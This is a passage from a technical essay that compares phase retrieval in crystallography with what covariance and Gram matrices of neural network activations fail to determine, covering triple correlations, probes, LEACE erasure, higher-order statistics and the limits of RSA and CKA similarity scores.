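Having no equal distances isn't quite enough either, as the two six-point sets on a line showed. *Phase Retrieval for Sparse Signals* (2013) approached the question through the turnpike problem, in which one has to place the exits on a road given only the distances between them. Zhang and Zhang summarise the resulting theorem. If all the distances are different and there are at least three points but not exactly six, the intensities determine both the positions and the strengths, up to the benign ambiguities. The intensities can also determine a signal when some distances are equal. According to *Fourier Phase Retrieval* (2017), almost all sparse signals are unique as long as their nonzero entries are not equally spaced.

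These one-dimensional results assume an isolated object, for which the intensities between the Bragg peaks are also available. The problem is harder for crystals, where only the intensities at the peaks are available. Bendory and Edidin prove that if atoms fill a fixed fraction of the sites in a cell, however small that fraction, some differences between atom positions must repeat once the cell is large enough.

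### What crystallographers know beforehand

Prior knowledge is needed because there are fewer measurements than unknowns. A density described by N numbers per cell has only about N/2 different intensities, because waves h and −h always have equal strength. The ring of eight sites, for example, has eight unknowns and five measurements. Without further assumptions, infinitely many densities would fit the data.

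The most useful assumption is that the density is sparse, meaning most of the cell is empty. Bendory and Edidin quote an estimate that strongly scattering atoms occupy about 1% of the sites in a typical protein crystal. They conjecture that the intensities determine almost every real signal with at most N/2 nonzero values, up to a shift, a reflection and a change of sign, provided the atoms have enough different separations.

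"Almost every" refers to the atoms' strengths, and it makes a difference even for {0, 1, 3, 4} and {0, 1, 2, 5}. These crystals are indistinguishable if all their atoms are identical. Now suppose that the atom at site 0 of the first crystal is twice as strong as the others. Its autocorrelation becomes 7, 3, 1, 3, 4 for shifts 0 to 4. Could atoms of strengths p, q, r and s at sites 0, 1, 2 and 5 produce the same values? Shifts 1 to 4 require

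q(p + r) = 3, pr = 1, s(p + r) = 3, qs = 2.

Multiplying the first and third equations gives qs(p + r)² = 9, so (p + r)² = 4.5 and p² + r² = 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Since q and s are equal, q² + s² = 4. The four squares add up to 6.5, but shift 0 requires 7, so no choice of strengths works for the second arrangement.

The atoms in real crystals come in a few kinds, such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, so their strengths are neither all equal nor arbitrary. Bendory and Edidin leave this finite-alphabet problem open because the combinatorics are intricate.

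More general theorems exist for signals that are sparse in a different sense. Edidin and Suresh (2023), in *The generic crystallographic phase retrieval problem*, consider signals made from a few members of a generic basis, a set of N building blocks with no special relationship to the lattice. If a signal uses at most about N/2 blocks, its intensities almost always determine it up to sign. At about N/4 blocks, there are no exceptions. Bendory, Dym and colleagues (2025), in *Phase Retrieval with Semi-algebraic and ReLU Neural Network Priors*, extend this to semi-algebraic sets, which are any sets that one can describe with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Sparse signals form such a set, and so do the possible outputs of a ReLU network that generates images. If the set has dimension M and we apply a generic linear transformation to it, then the intensities determine

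- almost every signal in the transformed set, up to sign, if M ≤ N/2;
- every signal in it, up to sign, if M ≤ N/4.

A rough dimension count explains these limits. Two signals from the set together have 2M degrees of freedom, and requiring their intensities to agree imposes about N/2 conditions. The ambiguous pairs should therefore form a set of dimension 2M − N/2. If M is below N/4, this dimension is negative, so there are no such pairs. If M is below N/2, the dimension is less than M, so only a lower-dimensional part of the original set can be ambiguous.

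The transformation is essential because it guarantees that the conditions are independent. Atoms on an untransformed lattice may be one of the exceptions, and Edidin and Suresh point out that homometric sets are exceptions. For example, the six-point sets are still homometric when placed on a ring of 1,000 sites. They fill 0.6% of the ring, far below the N/4 limit, and their longest distance is 17, so the ring doesn't change their distances.

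Chemical knowledge can often separate two crystals that have the same pairwise data, as it did for bixbyite. Positivity (the density is never negative) doesn't help when both crystals are made of ordinary atoms, because both satisfy it. Bendory and Edidin note that some algorithms use a minimum distance between atoms, a known number of heavy atoms, or the expected distribution of density values.

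### Products of three

Another remedy is to measure more than pairs. The triple correlation of a pattern x is

T(u, v) = Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢ₊ᵤ xᵢ₊ᵥ.

For identical atoms, the triple correlation T counts how many times each three-atom pattern occurs. It distinguishes the crystals {0, 1, 2, 5} and {0, 1, 3, 4} because only the first has three atoms in a row, which makes T(1, 2) equal to 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

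Triple correlations work because they retain phase information. Their Fourier components are the products F(h)F(k)F(h + k)*, and the angle of each product is φ(h) + φ(k) − φ(h + k), where φ(h) is the phase of F(h). Shifting the crystal changes φ(h) by an amount proportional to h, so the change cancels out of this combination. For h = k = 1, the structure factors given earlier produce (√2 i)² · 2 = −4 for {0, 1, 3, 4} and (1 + i)² · (−2i) = 4 for {0, 1, 2, 5}. The magnitudes agree because the two sets are homometric, but the angles are 180° and 0°.

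We can also use these angles to recover the phases one by one. Once we have φ(1), the combination for h = k = 1 gives φ(2), the one for h = 1 and k = 2 gives φ(3), and so on. The freedom in choosing φ(1) corresponds to shifting the crystal. A wave of zero strength has no phase, so it can interrupt this process. *On the determination of sets by their triple correlation* explains that if there are no such waves, the triple correlation determines the pattern up to a shift. Sometimes it still does when a few waves have zero strength. *Reconstruction of functions from their triple correlations* proves that the triple correlation determines every set of sites on a ring up to a shift if the ring's length is a product of two different primes, such as 15.

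On a ring of 32 sites it can fail completely. Deng and Moody (2009), in *How model sets can be determined by their two-point and three-point correlations*, describe these two sets:

- {0, 7, 8, 9, 12, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 26, 27, 29, 30}
- {0, 1, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 27, 30}

Each set contains exactly one site from every pair of opposite sites, so all the even-numbered waves vanish except wave 0. Among any h, k and h + k, at least one is even. If that even index is not 0, the product F(h)F(k)F(h + k)* is zero. If it is 0, the product reduces to an intensity times F(0), the number of atoms. The triple correlation therefore adds nothing to the pairwise data and cannot distinguish two such sets whose pairwise data agree.

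The outlook is better for quasicrystals, which mathematicians model with model sets. To make a model set, we take a lattice in a space with extra dimensions, keep the points whose extra coordinates fall inside a chosen region called the window, and then drop those coordinates. The set is *regular* if the boundary of the window has no volume. Deng and Moody prove that if the extra dimensions are ordinary continuous ones, pairwise and triple correlations together determine a regular model set, up to a shift and a negligible fraction of its points. In that case, the window's waves can vanish only at places too thin to interrupt the phases, which continue smoothly across them. Grimm and Baake had said the result holds for all regular model sets, but Deng and Moody used the two sets above to build exceptions in which one of the extra dimensions is a finite ring.

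An ordinary diffraction experiment does not measure triple correlations, but crystallographers can estimate the combinations of three phases that those correlations contain by assuming that the density is made of separate atoms and is never negative. The "direct methods" they use for small molecules are based on these estimates.

### Changing the crystal

Proteins are usually too large for that, and for a long time the most common method was isomorphous replacement. Crystallographers measure a crystal, add a few heavy atoms to it, usually by soaking it in a solution of a heavy-atom compound, and then measure it again. The original atoms must stay in place, and the unit cell must keep its size and shape. Green, Ingram and Perutz first used the method on a protein, haemoglobin, in 1954.

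Let F_P be a structure factor of the original protein crystal, F_H the contribution of the heavy atoms, and F_PH the structure factor of the altered crystal. If nothing else has moved, then F_PH = F_P + F_H. The steps are:

1. Measure |F_P| and |F_PH|.
2. Find the heavy atoms from a Patterson map of the differences between the two sets of intensities. This is much easier than solving the protein because there are so few of them.
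3. Calculate F_H from their positions, including its phase.
4. Solve for the protein's phase, using

|F_PH|² = |F_P|² + |F_H|² + 2|F_P||F_H| cos(φ_P − φ_H).

The only unknown in the last equation is φ_P, but two angles generally have the same cosine, so one heavy-atom crystal leaves two candidates for each phase. Crystallographers choose between them by using a second crystal with heavy atoms in other places or by making further assumptions about the density.

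Both outcomes occur on the ring of eight sites. Suppose the true crystal is {0, 1, 3, 4} and a heavy atom enters at site 6. Its distances to the other atoms are 2, 2, 3 and 3. No empty site in the alternative, {0, 1, 2, 5}, has those distances, so this single replacement rules it out. If the heavy atom enters at site 5 instead, its distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A heavy atom at site 4 of {0, 1, 2, 5} has the same distances, so the altered crystals are homometric too. With positions measured from the heavy atom, the two original structures differ only at wave 2 and its repeat, wave 6. At wave 2, their phases are −90° and +90°, which have the same cosine.

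### Uniqueness and stability

Everything so far has assumed perfect data. With real data, a unique answer is of little use if a small error in the intensities could lead to a very different structure. There may also be no sparse density that fits noisy intensities exactly, so the task becomes finding one that fits closely.

Zhang and Zhang measure stability with a number L for which

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ L · ‖I₁ − I₂‖,

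where x₁ and x₂ are two densities and I₁ and I₂ are their intensities. If L is small, densities with similar intensities must themselves be similar. Stability is *local* if this holds near the true density and *global* if it holds for all the densities under consideration.

Zhang and Zhang use separations that occur only once. At such a separation, the autocorrelation is the product of two atoms' strengths. If the pairwise products for three atoms are 6, 10 and 15, then the square of the first atom's strength is 6 × 10/15 = 4, so the strengths are 2, 3 and 5, or all three with the opposite sign. Zhang and Zhang assume that the atoms lie within a known, randomly chosen set of sites. If there are at most on the order of √N sites and atoms occupy a reasonable share of them, enough separations occur only once to guarantee local stability with high probability. The guarantee is weaker when some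 atoms are much fainter than others.

Positivity makes the stability global. The difference between the autocorrelations of x₁ and x₂ depends on x₁ − x₂ and on the midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2. If negative values are allowed, the midpoint can vanish even when the densities are far apart, as it does for x and −x, which have equal intensities. Nonnegative densities can't cancel in this way, so the midpoint has atoms wherever either density does, and the local argument applies to it. This may be part of why positivity is so helpful in practice, even though it can't separate homometric crystals. The theorem is consistent with that limit because it only compares densities within one set of sites, and a random set that is sparse enough is unlikely to contain a homometric pair.

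The √N limit is restrictive. If atoms fill 1% of a cell's sites, their number exceeds √N once the cell has more than 10,000 sites. In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, the guarantee always failed once the expected number of sites reached √N. But when they computed local stability directly, on grids of up to 1,600 sites, every sample was locally stable until the candidate sites filled about half the grid. Local stability therefore seems to continue well beyond the point where the guarantee fails.

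Even when the structure is unique and stable, finding it is a separate problem. Zhang and Zhang cite benchmarks by Elser, Lan and Bendory in which a standard algorithm's average number of steps grew roughly exponentially with the ratio of the squared number of atoms to the number of intensities. At a fixed density of atoms, that ratio grows in proportion to the size of the cell.

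## What a covariance matrix of activations leaves out

Each entry of a covariance matrix is labeled with the pair of units it describes, so homometry in the strict sense cannot arise. The procedure that rebuilds a figure from labeled distances works here too. A unit's centred activations on n inputs are the coordinates of a point in n dimensions. The covariances are the inner products of these points, divided by n, so they determine the points up to a rotation or reflection.

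Rotating a triangle or a crystal does not change its shape. In a network, the axes are the inputs, so a rotation replaces a unit's response to one input with a mixture of its responses to many. The covariances stay the same, but the activations can have different causes and depend on each other in different ways.

### Rotated sources

Suppose the activations x are mixtures of a few hidden sources s, such as properties of the input text, so that x = As. The sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and each column of A lists how strongly one source drives each unit. The covariance matrix is then AAᵀ. A rotation Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, so

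(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ,

and A and AQ produce the same covariances. For example, take two units driven by two sources:

unit 1 = 2s₁ + s₂, unit 2 = s₁ + 2s₂.

Both units have variance 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. Another pair of sources, t₁ and t₂, gives the same three numbers:

unit 1 = 2t₁ − t₂, unit 2 = 2.2t₁ + 0.4t₂.

In the first description, each source mainly drives one unit. In the second, t₁ drives both units about equally and t₂ hardly affects unit 2. The new sources are the old ones rotated by about 53°, with t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂ and t₂ = −0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂. Rotating them by any other angle would give the same covariance matrix.

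More data would help only for some sources. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and Gaussian (following a bell curve), then so are t₁ and t₂, and no statistic of any order can distinguish the two descriptions. If s₁ and s₂ are instead independent fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, then t₂ is ±0.2 whenever t₁ is ±1.4, and ±1.4 whenever t₁ is ±0.2. In that case t₁ and t₂ are uncorrelated but not independent, so an analyst with the full activations could tell that s₁ and s₂ are the simpler explanation.

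Psychologists ran into this problem long ago in factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few underlying abilities. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) gives the example of an exam whose results an analyst reduces to two factors, perhaps linguistic and logical-mathematical intelligence. Rotated factors often turned out to be easier to interpret, even though Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that every rotation fits equally well if the factors are Gaussian, which seems to make naming them pointless.

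Rohe and Zeng explain this with a theorem of Maxwell's, that independent variables look the same from every angle only if they are Gaussian. The popular Varimax method chooses a rotation using the fourth powers of the factor values, so it uses more than covariances. Rohe and Zeng prove that it can recover independent factors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time qualifies. (Independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders also rely on sources not being Gaussian.)

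The loss of phases in crystallography follows the same algebra in a more restricted setting, where the filter acts the same way at every moment. If the input e is a series of uncorrelated random pulses with unit variance, the filters 2e(t) + e(t − 1) and e(t) + 2e(t − 1) both produce a signal with variance 5 and a covariance of 2 between neighbouring moments. The two filters scale each frequency equally but shift its phase differently, so here the rotation Q amounts to a phase change at each frequency. Engineers face this ambiguity when they try to correct the distortion from an unknown communication channel. According to *Blind Channel Equalization* (2012), a Gaussian input provides only second-order information, which is not enough for a class of filters that includes the second one here, whose echo is stronger than the original pulse.

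Without a rule that ties the units together in this way, the covariance matrix leaves much more undetermined. Diffraction from a crystal with 100 sites per cell loses about 50 phases, whereas 100 sources can be rotated through 4,950 independent angles, one for every pair. Crystallographers also know that their densities consist of atoms. Interpretability researchers often guess that a network's sources are sparse, but they know nothing comparably firm about those sources.

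### Dependence among three units

Let x and y be independent fair signs, and let a third unit compute z = xy.

| x | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each column averages zero, and so does the product of any two columns. The covariance matrix therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as it would for three independent fair coin flips. But the product xyz is always 1 here, while for three coin flips it averages 0. If −1 stands for "true", z is the XOR of x and y, so a unit can compute XOR and have no correlation with either of its inputs.

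The Rudin–Shapiro sequence is a similar case, though the theorem behind it concerns autocorrelations, not covariance matrices.

Any two of the three columns are fully independent, so a more sensitive measure of pairwise dependence would not help. It would help in another standard example, y = |x|. If x is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, y averages 1.5 and its covariance with x is

(−2×0.5 + 1×0.5 − 1×0.5 + 2×0.5)/4 = 0,

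even though x determines y completely. Squaring x first reveals the connection, because the covariance of x² and y is 0.75.

Both examples depend on exact symmetry. If x and y each average 0.2 instead of 0, then x and xy have a covariance of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.192. The covariances also depend on which units the analyst records. A ReLU network would compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and each term has a covariance of 0.125 with |x|. So dependence with exactly zero covariance is probably uncommon in a real network, but a small covariance is still weak evidence that two units are independent.

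### Direction of influence

Suppose x, y and z each have variance 1. In a chain, x influences y, which influences z:

y = 0.5x + noise, z = 0.5y + noise.

In a fork, y influences both of the others:

x = 0.5y + noise, z = 0.5y + noise.

The chain, from x to y to z, and the fork, from y to both x and z, give the same correlations: 0.5 between x and y, 0.5 between y and z, and 0.25 between x and z. But intervening to set x to 2 raises the average of z to 0.5 in the chain and leaves it at 0 in the fork. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, uses a chain of this kind as a running example and adds that the reversed chain, from z to y to x, fits equally well if the noise is Gaussian. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) describes the same ambiguity for variables observed only through indirect indicators.

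The correlations do rule out a structure in which x and z both influence y and have no other connection, because x and z would then be uncorrelated. Their correlation of 0.25 is exactly 0.5 × 0.5, as we would expect if they were connected only through y. More generally, Ni cites Verma and Pearl's theorem that two causal graphs without loops imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Covariances can therefore reveal the links and some of their directions in a linear Gaussian system, if there are no hidden common causes and no effects happen to cancel.

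Further assumptions can settle the remaining directions. One is that the noise is non-Gaussian, but using this requires statistics beyond the covariance. Another is that the noise has the same variance in every variable. In a chain of three variables with noise variance 1 and effects of strength 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3, so the variable with the smallest variance must come first. Ni warns that this argument depends on the units of measurement. It is therefore a poor fit for ReLU networks, which have a rescaling symmetry.

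A covariance matrix does not show which of two correlated units influences the other. This problem does not arise in a crystal, where the vectors between atoms do not represent influence. It is less serious in networks than in most fields that use causal graphs, because the architecture already fixes many directions. During a single forward pass, a unit in an early layer can affect one in a later layer, but not the reverse. Hidden common causes are a harder problem. Units in the same MLP layer do not act on each other, so any correlation between them must come from something earlier, and an analyst who has recorded only that layer cannot identify it.

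### What three common methods can show

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the covariance matrix to find the directions along which the activations vary most. For the two units with variance 5 and covariance 4, the main direction weights both units equally and has variance 9, while the direction of their difference has variance 1. The sum of the two activations therefore captures 90% of the variance, more than any other single direction, for any activations with this covariance matrix.

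In the example, the sum is an equal mixture of s₁ and s₂, and the network need not compute it as a meaningful quantity. Similarly, PCA found a useful space but not the most natural directions within it when Rohe and Zeng applied it to a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and the words they contain. When they plotted the articles along the principal components, the points formed streaks that lined up with the axes only after a Varimax rotation.

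Researchers often use linear discriminant analysis (LDA) to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. The probe's direction is Σ⁻¹m, where m is the difference between the two classes' average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Suppose unit 1 averages 3 higher for true statements than for false ones, unit 2 has the same average for both, and the covariances within each class are those above. The direction is then proportional to (5, −4), so the probe computes 5 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2.

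Unit 2's average is unrelated to truth, but the unit gets a large weight because it shares much of unit 1's irrelevant variation, so subtracting it removes some of that noise. If the activations are Gaussian, a random true statement scores higher than a random false one about 94% of the time, compared with 83% for unit 1 alone. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that no other score can do better when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. With unlimited data of that kind, logistic regression, the most common way to train a probe, finds the same direction.

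The covariance matrix is hard to estimate from limited data. For the models in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), it has between 2.4 and 4.7 million free entries, and errors in these entries carry over into the probe.

A probe that works on new examples shows that the property is linearly readable from those activations, whether or not they are Gaussian, but not that the network reads it the same way. In the example, moving the activations along (5, −4) would lower unit 2, but a change from false to true does not lower it on average. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that probes based on the plain difference between class means were about as accurate as logistic regression, but their directions had a stronger causal effect on the model's outputs. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. If the property is z = xy and the units are x and y, both classes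 have average activations of zero, so m is zero and the probe has no direction to use.

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, makes the opposite use of the same numbers. It removes a property from the activations so that researchers can check whether the network still behaves as before. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activations, or equivalently when every activation has zero covariance with every class label. The method finds the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that achieves this:

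r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, P keeps only the directions correlated with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the two-unit example, LEACE leaves unit 2 unchanged and replaces unit 1's deviation from its average with 0.8 times unit 2's. This preserves the part of unit 1 predictable from unit 2. If half the statements are true, the mean squared change is 4.05, compared with 7.25 for setting unit 1 to a constant.

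If the model's behaviour changes after the edit, the later layers depended on what LEACE removed, which can include other information correlated with the property. If the behaviour stays the same, the network may still be using the property nonlinearly. In the XOR example, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and multiplying x and y still recovers z. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore also tests erasure against nonlinear classifiers. The LEACE paper argues that linear erasure may often be enough, since earlier research suggests that networks represent many features in linear subspaces.

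Covariances computed separately for each class can expose some of what remains. In the XOR example, the overall covariance of x and y is 0, but it is 1 when z = +1 and −1 when z = −1. (This is a third-order statistic if the label counts as a variable.) *MANCE* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes recover concepts from such differences after LEACE. It removes two more directions, for a total of at most three out of hundreds or thousands, and finds that removing more does not reduce this leakage. Some nonlinear information survives, and removing it requires a separate procedure.

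Removing the differences between classes completely can leave traces that reveal the class. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) points out that this can happen with a quadratic version of LEACE, because it applies a different transformation to each class. In the paper's experiments, erasing linear information about the classes consistently slowed a new network's learning, while quadratic erasure had mixed effects.

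### Do trained networks use more than pairs?

The same question applies to a network's training data. If networks responded only to the means and covariances of their inputs, analysts could ignore the data's higher-order statistics. Researchers have tested this by changing or removing those statistics and observing how the networks perform.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, started with a single artificial neuron learning to separate two classes of points. At first its weights lined up with the difference between the class means. They then moved towards the LDA direction, and finally beyond it, as fourth-order cumulants came into play. (Cumulants are combinations of averages that isolate what each order adds to the orders below it. For a Gaussian, all of them beyond the second order are zero.)

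Refinetti and colleagues then trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained copies of it on artificial images drawn from a Gaussian distribution for each class, with that class's mean and covariance but no other structure. On real photographs, the copies matched the original network for about the first 50 training steps. Copies trained on images from two increasingly realistic image generators matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The generators' images differ from real ones in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the longer times which order of statistics mattered. The researchers could not add one order at a time, because no distribution has nonzero third-order cumulants and zero cumulants at every higher order.

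Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. In one test, they edited images of one class to have the means and covariances of another. Early in training, networks often classified the edited images as the new class. One type of classifier did so over 40% of the time after about 1,000 steps, against 10% by chance. In the other test, they used random images with the correct low-order statistics and as little other structure as possible. Accuracy on these images also rose early in training, then fell, often to below chance. The drop was small for simple datasets such as handwritten digits, where means and covariances are enough to generate recognisable images.

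Language models follow a similar course at first. Belrose and colleagues tested the Pythia models on random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. The models' predictions improved and then worsened during training. In the larger models they later improved again, apparently because those models had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier tokens. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built artificial texts that preserve interactions only among up to a chosen number of tokens. Transformers stopped improving on the low-order interactions while continuing to learn the higher-order ones.

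*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (Bardone, Merger and Goldt, 2026) extended the result to models that generate images by removing noise. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network removed noise equally well from CIFAR-10 photographs and from Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. After that, it did better on the photographs.

They also proved why the order might matter, using a simplified model with d-dimensional data. Learning a direction that is visible in the covariance takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while learning one visible only in fourth-order cumulants takes at least on the order of d³. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is a million samples instead of a hundred. But if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, the higher-order direction also needs only about d samples. In *Learning from higher-order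 correlations, efficiently* (2023), Székely, Bardone and colleagues studied a related classification problem and found that neural networks succeeded with on the order of d² samples, while methods with fixed random features did no better than guessing.

This research is limited because it mostly uses data whose higher-order structure is either natural and hard to control or artificial and rigid. *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) offers a data generator between these extremes, with separate controls for properties such as skewness.

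These experiments concern a network's input data, and covariances may describe its inner layers better. Refinetti and colleagues cite an analysis by Fischer and colleagues in which Gaussian correlations dominated processing in the inner layers, while the input layers were also sensitive to higher-order statistics. Both findings can hold because a nonlinear unit can turn a higher-order statistic into a lower-order one. If a unit computes z = xy, a difference that was visible only in products of x and y appears in that unit's average.

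### When a Gaussian approximation is enough

Means and covariances are enough to answer some questions, whatever the distribution. For example, they determine the best linear prediction of one activation from others under squared error. If the activations are exactly Gaussian, means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so there is no higher-order dependence to miss. But it can then be impossible to recover the rotation of the sources or the direction of influence from the activations alone, because non-Gaussian structure is one of the few things that could reveal them. An analyst would need the weights or an intervention to determine them.

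In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many weakly related contributions, so its total is nearly Gaussian before the nonlinear function acts on it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of such a network without running any inputs through it. They start with the means and covariances of Gaussian inputs and use the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn.

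The method can also track higher-order cumulants. If it tracks them up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With means and covariances alone, K is 2, so doubling the width cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions. In experiments with ReLU networks up to 256 units wide, the wider networks showed the same trend. Accuracy tends to fall with depth, and at small widths tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

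Even in these networks, the Gaussian approximation predicts an average output from known weights, which is easier than working out a mechanism from covariances. Training also undermines the approximation, because it selects weights for their effect on the loss, so they are no longer random. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because its accuracy is guaranteed only for random networks.

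## Similarity scores between networks: RSA and CKA

Because the size of a Gram matrix does not depend on the number of units, researchers can show the same inputs to two networks, or to a network and a mouse, and compare the two Gram matrices. The best-known scores for this are representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in neuroscience in 2008, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. A high score does not by itself show that two systems work in the same way.

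### How the scores work

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two networks on the same n inputs, with one row per input. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, compute RSA in three steps:

1. For every pair of inputs i and j, find the distance between rows i and j of X.
2. Do the same for Y, keeping the pairs in the same order.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. It is 1 if both networks put the pairs in the same order, from most similar to least similar.

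Linear CKA, the most common version of CKA, also takes three steps:

1. Subtract each unit's average, which gives X_c and Y_c.
2. Compute the centred Gram matrices K = X_cX_cᵀ and L = Y_cY_cᵀ.
3. Multiply matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The result is 1 when one centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the other.

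The small network from the beginning has activations (3, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 3) for inputs A, B and C. The distances are 3 for A–B, 3 for A–C and about 4.24 for B–C. The second network, with activations (1, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1), has the same distances and the same centred Gram matrix. The RSA and CKA scores between the two networks are therefore exactly 1, even though their third-order statistics have opposite signs.

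Both scores depend on the activations only through Gram matrices. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, where G = XXᵀ, and subtracting row and column averages from G gives K. If we rotate the units, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, the rotation cancels out of G just as a rotation of the sources cancelled out of the covariance matrix, so neither score changes. (Some versions of RSA use correlations between rows instead of distances. They first subtract each row's average over the units, so only rotations that preserve this average leave them unchanged.)

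A Gram matrix, like a covariance matrix, records which pair each entry describes, so strict homometry cannot arise, but the similarity scores discard more information than the matrices do. CKA ignores overall scale, RSA keeps only the order of the distances, and both reduce a large table to one number. With 500 inputs, RSA compares two lists of 124,750 distances, and a score of 0.96 could come from small disagreements everywhere or large ones in a few places.

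### Different organisation, same scores

Bertram and colleagues tested whether deliberately changing how a network's units are organised would affect the scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In each network, two convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters across the image) produce 800 activations, and a final layer turns these into a score for each digit.

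They trained 20 networks in the ordinary way and another 20 with an additional objective for the 800 units. This objective assigned each unit to the digit that activated it most, pulled units assigned to the same digit towards similar responses, and pushed the rest apart. It hardly affected accuracy, which was 98.6% for the ordinary networks and 98.3% for the clustered ones.

In the following table, the first three rows measure similarity to the ordinary networks.

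| Measure | Ordinary | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Neuron-side similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that drive different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Tendency of channels with similar weights to prefer the same digit | 0.277 | 0.501 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

RSA and CKA did not distinguish the two groups, but every other measure in the table did. The clustered networks relied on less overlapping sets of units for different digits, and their weights were more clearly divided by digit. The weakest result is the difference in accuracy on blurred images, which was significant when averaged over the heavy blur levels but not at any single one.

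The scores are weakly sensitive to clustering. When Bertram and colleagues made the additional objective five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, while the neuron-side similarity fell to 0.284. The scores in the main experiment are also below 1, so the Gram matrices were not identical. Homometric crystals, by contrast, have exactly the same Patterson map. Bertram and colleagues also acknowledge a confound in the experiment. The clustering objective both sharpened the units' responses and changed the weights, so we can't tell which change produced the other differences.

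Recordings from mice gave similar results. Two samples of about 100 neurons each were drawn from 1,139 in the retina, one spread across the full range of response types and the other concentrated in ten tight groups. The concentrated sample should represent the whole retina less well, but its RSA score with the full population was 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the spread-out sample.

The neuron-side similarity is the remedy that Bertram and colleagues propose. They treat each neuron as a point whose position reflects its responses to the inputs, and measure the distances between all pairs of neurons in each network. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance then looks for the matching between the two sets of neurons that makes these distances agree best. In symbols, it minimises

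Σ |Cᵢᵢ′ − C′ⱼⱼ′|² πᵢⱼ πᵢ′ⱼ′,

where C and C′ contain the distances within each network and πᵢⱼ is the extent to which neuron i is matched with neuron j.

So the remedy is also pairwise, but it compares neurons instead of inputs, and nobody knows beforehand which neurons correspond. It would still distinguish the trapezoid from the kite, because it matches points instead of individual distances, and no matching of the four points makes all six distances agree. But it doesn't capture what each neuron responds to, so if all the specialists for 3 became specialists for 7 and vice versa, the distances between neurons would stay the same. Bertram and colleagues don't claim that the measure identifies causal circuits, and they have not yet tested it on networks whose circuits are known to differ.

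### Same activations, different updates

Researchers also use similarity scores to predict transfer, which is how much training on one task will help with another. Sweeney (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Updates* that these predictions can fail even when the two tasks produce identical activations.

A network's output layer multiplies the final activations a by a matrix of weights to get a score for each possible answer. The error e lists, for each answer, the predicted probability minus the correct value (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others). During training, a single example changes the output weights along the direction eaᵀ. For two examples, the inner product of these directions is

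(a·a′)(e·e′).

Suppose two tasks use the same photographs and the same network. One task is to decide whether the animal is a cat or a dog, and the other is to decide whether the photo was taken indoors or outdoors. If the network assigns probability only to the two answers for the task at hand, typical errors over all four answers would be (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0) for the first task and (0, 0, 0.6, −0.6) for the second. Their inner product is zero, so the two tasks' updates to the output weights are perpendicular, whatever the activations are. Yet the CKA between the tasks is 1, as it is when we compare a task with itself. Sweeney concludes that no formula can convert CKA into the similarity of the output-layer updates.

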